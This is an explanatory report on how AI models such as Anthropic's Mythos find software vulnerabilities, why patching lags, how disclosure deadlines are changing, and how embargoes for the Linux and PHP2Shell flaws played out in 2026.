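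The safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company was confident in them and had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer risky requests instead. According to VKTR, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the user was told. At the same time, Anthropic released Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards removed, initially to organizations that already had Mythos Preview.

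This arrangement withholds one use of the model from the public rather than the whole model. Most people lose little by it, but a classifier can't easily tell a company testing its own network from a criminal attacking someone else's. A determined user may also find a jailbreak. Within days, an alleged jailbreak led the US government to order the withdrawal of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional classifiers.

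Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. On October 6 the company opened a larger program with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for a level based on the work they do. Members of Project Glasswing moved to a level called Specialized Access.

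## Finding and repairing flaws faster with AI

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders a few months' head start. That time could protect people only if maintainers repaired the flaws the model found and users installed the repairs. Finding flaws is now the easiest of these steps. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Repairing flaws and installing the repairs still depend on people, and there are not many more of them than before.

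### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library for encrypted connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit that forged certificates, the files a website uses to prove its identity. Anthropic explained in May that an attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

A finding like this begins as a candidate, which may be only a crash or a suspicion. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of this work. The maintainers then decide whether they agree with the report and, if they do, write, test and release a patch.

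wolfSSL's maintainers had released theirs by late May. But wolfSSL is a component of other products, so a company that built it into a router must put the new version into the router's own software, and the router's owner must install that. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release the fix, which can be long before the person using the router is safe.

### Glasswing's numbers

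Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans itself. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first set to a security mailing list and noted that "disclosed" in these totals means reported to maintainers, not made public. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) adds the number confirmed at the time. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

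| Open-source flaws of any severity | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had confirmed, because some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. By May, these made up 1,129 of the 1,596 reports, and some may be false alarms.

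By May, maintainers had patched 0.4% of the candidate flaws and 6% of the flaws reported to them. By November, they had patched 1.7% of the candidates and 12% of the reported flaws. The share of reported flaws is the fairer measure of maintainers' work, since they can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of.

In May the model rated 6,202 of its candidate flaws high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these by then and confirmed the rating for about 62%. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of them.

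Press accounts often mixed these groups. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in 1,000 open-source projects, with only 97 patched. But Glasswing's partners found the 10,000 in their own software. The 97 patches were for flaws found in Anthropic's separate scan, including minor ones. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarizes a Reuters report, puts Glasswing's total at over 100,000 flaws between April and July. Outsiders can't tell how many of those the partners repaired.

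By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the remaining flaws, roughly 4,100, were already known or unlikely to be fixed by the maintainers. Anthropic says many others are real but still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Keeping these flaws secret even from the people who could repair them uses up the head start without improving protection, though sending every report at once might only shift the backlog to the maintainers.

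### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that in September Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger is a public list of hashes that lets outsiders check later what the company had found. By November the dashboard counted 629 and the ledger 217. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) both used the ledger's figure.

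The German site KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, tried to reconcile the two numbers. According to its *Glasswing* (2026), maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they answered the reports, and the ledger marks 217 of those flaws as fixed. The higher number is therefore the better measure of repairs. But the ledger is meant to make Anthropic's claims checkable, and it isn't much help if it leaves two thirds of the repairs unmarked.

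VulnCheck also took the jump in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. This seems to be a misreading, because *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates to maintainers, who had to read about the same bug twice, and its total of reported flaws fell when it stopped counting them. Garrity's better evidence of rediscovery is the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

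His strongest point concerns severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic first reports the flaws that look most serious, and a selection of the highest ratings will contain many that are too high. Claude may overrate severity less across all the candidates. But the maintainers receive the selection, and if nearly every report is rated high or critical, the rating no longer helps them decide where to start.

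### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period maintainers had before publication. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself and probably missed some. Its reports were also adding work for maintainers who were already overloaded.

The November figures make the first reason look weak. By then every report sent before May 22 was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, about three in five would still have had no patch. Some of the unpatched reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic will have missed some silent repairs, but these are very unlikely to account for all of the roughly 1,000 reports without a patch.

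Maintainers' overload is a bigger reason that flaws remain unpatched. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about three. The gap between the two totals widened from 1,500 flaws to nearly 4,500. At the same rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

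Anthropic also wrote in May that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. There could still be a long backlog, because this average includes only flaws that have been patched.

### Companies repairing their own code

Repairs have gone much faster where the people who find a flaw also own the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that also proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with the publicly available Opus 4.7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an even larger number of fixes in Anthropic's own systems, though an "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in wolfSSL.

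A company scanning its own code chooses when to start and can have its engineers review the results that week. They know how customers use the product, so they can quickly dismiss a finding in code that no attacker can reach. The company doesn't have to write a report for outsiders or negotiate a publication date. If the software runs on the company's own servers, it can also install the patch itself.

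Open-source maintainers often have none of these advantages. Many are volunteers who may not have time for the reports they receive. According to Anthropic, some asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. This request is sensible, because a report that nobody has time to read doesn't protect users and may delay a repair already under way.

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described this burden in October, a week before the emergency known as PHP2Shell. The team, which handles security for the programming language PHP, had published 15 vulnerabilities since July 1 and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability, and it still had a backlog. AI has made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes the team as long as confirming a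 real bug. The team sorts and tests reports with help from OpenAI's Daybreak Red, a service restricted to approved defenders, but people still make every decision.

The maintainers of curl responded by giving up some secrecy. Since October 26, they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and they handle only the more serious ones in private. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. In recent years, over 90% of submissions had quickly proved to be below high severity. Attackers can now read about a minor flaw before there is a patch, but more people can help repair it, and the few who handle private reports have more time for serious flaws. The new rule will be harder to justify if attackers can combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

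Curl also joined OSS Scanner, a service for projects willing to receive findings that no human has reviewed. On November 5, the curl project received one automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg noted that the project had asked for this, and that other people with good AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one at a time. By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 34 published reports from the service. Curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

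That record is much worse than the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's security firms have confirmed, but the two figures measure different things. The firms count a bug as real even if the maintainers would never fix it, for example because it lies in code that attackers can't normally reach. They had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and curl is unusually well tested. A maintainer deciding whether to enroll should still give more weight to curl's experience, because OSS Scanner's findings don't go through the firms. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with their serious reports.

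### Sending engineers along with the findings

In June, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a program to reduce maintainers' workload with help from engineers at the security company Trail of Bits. The engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding by hand, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They write patches and tests in the form the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide what to accept.

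OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of security issues and dozens of accepted patches from work on 19 projects. Dozens out of hundreds may be no better than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard, although OpenAI was reporting on an initial sprint and many repairs were still in progress. Without exact numbers, nobody can say which approach repairs more flaws for the same money. Anthropic reaches far more projects and includes a suggested patch where it can. OpenAI's approach probably takes maintainers less time per flaw, because someone else has done the checking, but it can grow only as fast as Trail of Bits and its partners can find engineers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reported that more than 30 projects had signed up.

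Some of the engineers' work should remain useful after they leave. They used a model to build a system for testing one program with random input in less than a day. Trail of Bits said this job would normally take at least several weeks. A maintainer can keep running such a system to catch new mistakes before release.

Akrites is another attempt to share the work. The Linux Foundation launched it on June 25 with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Policy Pulse* describes it as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. If it works, several companies that find the same flaw could deal with one team instead of each writing to the same volunteer.

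### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the patch. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help to find and repair flaws planted in real open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11.

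Two months later Google DeepMind presented CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests whether the patch breaks anything else. Google had contributed 72 of CodeMender's patches to open-source projects in six months, and people reviewed each one before submission. OpenAI has since reported much larger numbers for its tool Codex Security. According to SecurityWeek, human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 of the tool's fixes by June 2026, and it had resolved another 500,000 findings automatically. The article gives no error rate for the automatic ones.

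The usual way to check a patch is to confirm that the program still compiles, that it passes its old tests and that the known exploit no longer works. A bad patch can pass all three checks. Suppose a program crashes when an image file gives a false width. A patch that rejects every image above a certain width would stop the crash, but it would also reject legitimate large images and might leave the same mistake in the code that reads the height.

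*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* measured how often such checks accept inadequate patches. The researchers ran three automated repair systems on 209 past flaws from 20 projects. Of the patches that passed the usual checks, over 40% failed the new tests that developers had written when they repaired the same flaws. Not all of those patches left a security hole, because some of the tests also enforce a project's conventions, but a maintainer could not have accepted them without more work.

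AI-written patches can still be useful despite these results. A nearly correct patch can show a maintainer where the mistake is, and newer models probably do better. But a person who knows the program still has to read each patch, which takes time from the same overworked people.

### Deadlines for other people's software

AI companies also decide how long to give a maintainer before publishing a flaw. Anthropic currently allows 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that models can now help write fixes, and that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but doesn't give a rate.

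Google's Project Zero changed its rules three days earlier, for similar reasons. Silvanovich writes in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. It can no longer negotiate over each flaw, so it has abolished the grace period and will publish on a fixed day whether or not a patch exists.

The table compares these rules with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

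| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline if there is no patch | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | None |
| Technical details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | On the fixed deadline | Usually with the maintainer's consent |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days | May publish, with no set period |
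| More time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Five exceptions in 12 years | Case by case |

Google consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports, and they warned against shortening the deadline all at once. They said attackers would learn of flaws that vendors had not yet had time to repair. Vendors might also repair the flaws Google reported ahead of more dangerous ones reported by others, or decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Google therefore chose to shorten the deadline in steps. The vendors obviously stood to benefit from a slower change, but their worry about priorities is valid, because a deadline makes a flaw urgent whether or not it is dangerous.

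OpenAI's policy is much more lenient. OpenAI normally publishes a flaw only with the maintainer's consent, though it may go ahead if the maintainer doesn't respond or doesn't act with appropriate diligence. The lack of a fixed publication date suits a volunteer who is doing their best, but it also gives a rich software company little reason to hurry. The policy dates from September 2025, when OpenAI expected it to change substantially as AI automated more security work.

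Anthropic has enforced its deadlines less strictly than they are written. In November it admitted that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero, by contrast, once refused Microsoft a two-day extension. Anthropic's leniency is understandable when the maintainer is a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read, but companies that could afford the repairs may conclude that they can miss the deadlines too. The new deadlines also exclude findings that no human has reviewed, which made up 63% of the reports on the November dashboard. A deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so nothing limits how long Anthropic can take to report a confirmed flaw.

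### After the patch

Anthropic and Google disagree about how soon to publish a flaw's technical details after a patch is released. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, so that users can install the patch. Google has dropped its own 30-day wait because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Silvanovich calls the assumption that no time passes between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that view, withholding the details mainly gives users a false sense of safety.

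For now, Google's new rule will sometimes keep the details private for longer. If a vendor releases a patch on day 20, Google used to publish on day 50 and will now wait until day 90. If the patch arrives on day 85, Google will publish on day 90 instead of day 115. Once the limit falls to 30 days, nearly everyone will have less time before publication.

If Google is right about attackers, they can learn from every patch how to attack people who haven't installed it. This strengthens Rescorla's old doubt about looking for flaws, since finding more flaws means publishing more patches. But AI also makes attackers more likely to find flaws themselves, and this matters more. If they would eventually find four out of five flaws, repair reduces the total damage as long as attacks made while a flaw is secret would do more than a quarter as much harm as attacks made after it becomes public.

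So far, attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. Either quick repairs had made the others useless, or attackers had easier ways in. The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

Installation is easiest to speed up where the vendor controls it. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox during safety tests of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits. Five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox then withdrew. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the patch. If that is right, several teams had been relying on the same flaw, and one quick repair made their work useless. OpenAI also found three flaws in Chrome that Google repaired within days of introducing them. Users don't need to install a patch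 if the developer catches the mistake before release.

Older equipment can't be protected this way. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital has to test a patch for a medical device and find a time when no patient needs it. Google suggests preparing other defenses, such as temporarily switching off the part of a program that contains the flaw. Anthropic accepts that critical infrastructure may need more than 30 or 45 days and promises to agree on a schedule with the vendor. For such systems, finding ten times as many flaws brings little protection until someone can install the repairs ten times as fast or do without the vulnerable feature in the meantime.

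## Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and PHP2Shell: secrecy before a patch

When AI makes security flaws easier to find, people who agree to keep a flaw secret have less time before someone else learns of it. Three serious flaws from 2026 give some idea of how much less. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag were in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. PHP2Shell was in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites.

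### Two Linux flaws in the spring

On April 29, the security company Theori published Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux that was almost nine years old. Anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could use it to take full control of that machine, including an intruder who had stolen an employee's password. It didn't give access to outsiders who had no account. A Theori researcher had suspected one part of Linux, and the company's AI tool found the flaw there in about an hour.

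Theori reported Copy Fail to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, on March 23, and they added a fix to the public source code on April 1. But most people get Linux from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which build their own packages, and nobody had told the distributors about the flaw or warned them that the fix was urgent. When Theori published the flaw with a working exploit, five weeks after reporting it, most distributors had no update ready. Two days later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws that attackers were using.

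Dirty Frag gave an attacker much the same power as Copy Fail, but Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, did tell the distributors. On May 7, Kim and the distributors agreed to keep the flaw secret for five days. Within hours, someone outside the group published an exploit for part of the flaw, apparently after reading a fix that was already visible in the kernel's public code. Kim then published the full details with the distributors' agreement, although they had no patches ready.

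Open-source projects are especially prone to this because their developers normally discuss and store fixes in public. A fix can therefore reveal the flaw before any user can install it.

### Anand's case against the 90-day deadline

That month the security researcher Himanshu Anand wrote in a blog post that the 90-day disclosure deadline was dead. He described a flaw that about ten unconnected people had found within six weeks. If ten honest people can find a flaw that quickly, a criminal probably can too, and a vendor that takes 90 days to repair it protects nobody. Anand had also used AI to turn a published patch into a working exploit in about 30 minutes. He wanted vendors to repair critical flaws immediately.

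The two observations call for different remedies. If many people find the same flaw, the vendor has to write the patch sooner, and a shorter deadline may help. If attackers can build an exploit from a patch in half an hour, the length of the deadline hardly matters, because the danger begins when the patch comes out. Users then need to install the patch faster or have some other protection until they do.

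Both observations are anecdotes. People remember and write about the flaw that ten others also reported, not the ones that nobody else noticed. Duplicate reports were common in popular products with reward programs even before AI. Maintainers had already patched only 18 of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had confirmed by November, which makes ten finders in six weeks look unusual, although that count leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. The 30 minutes also depends on the flaw, because some patches make the attack almost obvious, while others fix a mistake that takes great skill to exploit.

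Anand was right about the direction of change, and Google and Anthropic have since decided to shorten their deadlines for similar reasons. But Dirty Frag, which had an embargo of only five days, suggests that a shorter period of secrecy doesn't solve the problem.

### The flaw PHP's developers half knew about

PHP2Shell is the nickname for two related flaws in how PHP handles memory when a request fails partway through. Under the right conditions, either could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the fullest history. The foundation is a nonprofit that pays several of the language's core developers, so it was largely describing its own mistakes.

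In 2024 one of these developers was fixing a problem found by an outside security audit and noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. The team thought an attack was possible in theory, but nobody found a practical one, and other problems seemed more urgent. The developers drew up several fixes. One would have broken existing programs, another might have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. PHP's security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources. The team is now moving to majority votes.

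Hardly anyone outside the team knew of the problem, so nobody could press for a decision. A deadline might have forced one, but would have been hard to justify in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit the flaw. Publishing the suspicion would also have shown attackers where to look.

On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. On August 11, Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on August 24, and OpenAI sent more on September 18. From August 11, fixing the flaw was the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security.

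Two reports in one day support Anand less than they seem to, because Calif and OpenAI were examining PHP in the same weeks, in connection with the same program and probably with similar models. Their reports show how fast a concentrated search can find such a flaw, but they are weaker evidence that criminals already had it. The foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it credits the August reports, not that scan, with making the danger clear, so the flaw may not have been obvious even to a very capable model.

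### Ten weeks and nearly a hundred organizations

PHP released the patches on October 21, 71 days after the first August reports. Volker Dusch, who works on AI and security at the foundation, explained the delay in Barnes's interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026). The same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and the developers had to find every one, because missing one would mean another emergency release.

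They also had to get the patch to users. PHP publishes source code, which distributors turn into packages, and other companies build products on those packages. The team helped prepare patches for some old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the team didn't know personally. Firms such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for websites, prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not yet installed the patch.

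That preparation is the best argument for the embargo, because the Linux distributors had no chance to do the same for Copy Fail. If Calif had published in August, every affected site would have waited weeks for a patch while a few engineers worked through PHP's code.

The repair met a 90-day deadline but would have missed the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will set for critical flaws from January 2027. A finder who strictly followed that limit would have published on September 10, 41 days before the patch. Anthropic's rules allow some extra time, and few repairs are this difficult. But the hardest flaws to repair may be in software that everyone uses, where early publication would do the most damage.

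Preparing this thoroughly meant telling many people. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, says that close to 100 vendors were observing the embargo. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks is about 90% with ten vendors but only 37% with a hundred. Coordinators can reduce the risk by telling most of the group late. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, received the details only on October 17, five days before the planned release. But anyone told late has less time to prepare, and some distributors were still building their packages when the news got out.

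### Two days of leaks

On October 20, a user of the forum Hacker News wrote that a "reliable source" expected an announcement about two severe PHP flaws. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to this post. Others spread the claim and the flaws' catalog numbers on social media. The security firm watchTowr, which knew of the embargo, publicly confirmed the claim. The user later said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

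The rumors contained no technical details and slightly exaggerated the severity score. PHP moved its release from October 22 to October 21. It decided not to publish immediately because many users would have had no easy way to update.

Calif made things worse that evening by mistakenly publishing a video of its exploit working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating. The next morning Chainguard published patched versions of PHP more than six hours before anyone else.

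The times in the table come from Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) and Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), and the early signs of attack come from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

| October 2026, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | First recorded attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
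| 20th, about 15:00 | Catalog numbers begin to circulate |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif publishes its video by mistake |
| 20th, 21:57 | A request resembling an attack reaches OffSeq's decoy servers |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions |
| 21st, 08:36 | GreyNoise's decoys record a scan for PHP2Shell |
| 21st, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

### The dispute over Chainguard

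Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision on LinkedIn the next day. He wrote that by Tuesday night, October 20, several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He added that a lot of information was already public, and that his own team had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort. He said the usual guidelines let a member release early once there is evidence of attacks, and he apologized for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers.

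Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. He accused Chainguard of acting without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both statements could be true if Lorenc told the other vendors but not PHP's maintainers. Neither man has said exactly whom Lorenc told, or when.

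There is good evidence that people were trying to attack PHP before the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded the October 17 attempt. This was three days before the leak, so somebody had found the flaw independently, or word had already spread, or a member of the group was testing an exploit. OffSeq received its first suspicious request two hours after Calif's video, but its decoys only imitate a server, so nobody can tell whether the request would have worked on a real one.

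There is no evidence of a successful attack. The foundation examined several supposed exploits that circulated on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Dusch looked into some of the social media screenshots claiming success and found that the attacks worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

So the two sides partly disagree about what "exploits in the wild" means. Lorenc had grounds to act if it means attempts, but apparently not if it means successful attacks. Counting attempts would make embargoes nearly worthless because, as Barnes points out, someone is always probing.

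Lorenc had a better argument than the reports of attacks. His team had found the flaw in one night after a vague hint, and by Tuesday everyone on the internet had the same hint. An attacker with a good model might have had an exploit by Wednesday morning. But that is a reason to bring everyone's release forward. The PHP team had considered doing so, and had moved the release as early as it thought the distributors could manage.

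Users who installed Chainguard's version gained about six hours of protection. Lorenc notes that anyone could download it, but few organizations could switch to another company's build of PHP overnight. The release also let attackers compare the old and new versions while most users had no practical way to install a fix. No successful attack from those six hours is known, so the early release probably did little harm or good.

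It may do more harm to the next embargo. Coordinators may leave out companies they no longer trust, or tell everyone later, and either way some users will get their patches late. Agreeing in advance on what evidence would end the embargo, and who would decide, would have prevented most of this argument.

### What a hint gives away

Lorenc's account of how his team found the flaw may matter more than the quarrel. On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the team gave a frontier model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and the model found the same problem. On Saturday the team received the full report and confirmed that some of the model's findings matched it.

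PHP is a large product, yet its name was apparently enough for Chainguard to find a flaw. When Project Zero started announcing which products it had found flaws in, it reasoned that the name of a large product helps an attacker very little. But the PHP hint came from a capable researcher who considered the flaw worth mentioning, so Chainguard also knew that a search was likely to succeed.

Lorenc's account warrants some caution. He was explaining why he had broken an embargo, and that decision looks better if the flaw was easy to find. He said that "some" of the findings matched the original report, but not how many of the others were false alarms. An attacker without that report would have had to test each finding. Chainguard also employs experts and can afford a lot of computing, but so do organized criminals and intelligence services.

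In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, compares the affair with a famous embargo from 2008. Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could have planted false answers that sent people who typed in their bank's name to a criminal's website. Kaminsky asked Moussouris, then at Microsoft, to help bring the affected vendors together, and the vendors prepared their patches in secret. She describes it as the first attempt to coordinate a disclosure among so many parties.

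The vendors wrote the patches so that working out their purpose took some skill. Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had time to install the patches. Thirteen days after the patches came out, the security firm Matasano accidentally published a blog post that revealed the flaw.

People broke embargoes by accident long before they had AI. But in 2008 the secret held for almost two weeks after the patches came out, while in 2026 it got out a day before they did. Moussouris thinks the research community is now too large to keep quiet just because someone asks politely, and she says that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." As AI helps more people find a flaw, more people also have to join the embargo, which makes a leak more likely.

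Kaminsky's other precaution, disguising the patch, may be losing its value too. It helps only if the people who study the patch are in a hurry or lack the skill to understand it, and a model can compare every changed line.

### What attackers managed to do

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 in response to PHP2Shell, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) adds that many did so as a precaution before the patches appeared. Those that stayed online spent much of the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether they had installed it.

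Many servers remained vulnerable. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses that ran PHP. At least 758,000 of them openly reported a version that PHP no longer maintains, while 85,000 had been fully up to date before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

By October 28, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempted attacks from 414 addresses. Only two had succeeded, both from the same address and against decoys that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. These figures don't give a success rate for real websites, because GreyNoise doesn't say what share of its decoys were vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on October 26 that a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoys, which he had configured in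 a way that made the attack easier. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement that had linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

The first serious report of victims came two days later, when the security company Dream described a campaign in which suspected Chinese hackers had used PHP2Shell to take over 25 servers. Arghire's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026) adds that two of the servers belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. The targets seem to have been firewalls running outdated software, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) notes that the attackers used AI.

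PHP2Shell alone did not give the attackers full control of the firewalls, so they combined it with a second flaw, in Linux, Dream's Kfir Fleischer explained in Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). That flaw, called Fragnesia, is closely related to Dirty Frag and had been public since May. Dream's account is one company's reading of the files it recovered, but it is plausible that a skilled group wrote an exploit for one product and used it on a few targets.

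No mass attack seems to have followed. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or the industry had overreacted. There would be little reason to ask this if millions of websites had been compromised.

### Why there was no mass attack

The embargo can explain only part of this. It seems to have kept the attack from most criminals between August 11 and October 20, which gave distributors and operators of traffic filters time to prepare defenses that did not exist in August. But the attack was no longer secret by the evening of October 21, and a large share of servers was still unpatched a week later, so something else must have protected them.

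The most likely explanation is that the attack is difficult. Jake Knott of watchTowr said after nearly a week that the whole industry had been "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" and still had no exploit that worked reliably on whatever server it targeted. An attack on PHP's memory has to suit the PHP version, the settings and how busy the server is. That is consistent with the favorable setup on the Perplexity decoys and with Dream's report, in which hackers wrote separate profiles for different versions of the same firewall.

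This is also the clearest evidence against treating Anand's 30 minutes as a general rule. Hundreds of people had the patches from October 21, and the first publicly confirmed successful attacks came about five days later, on decoys. Some attackers may have succeeded sooner without disclosing it.

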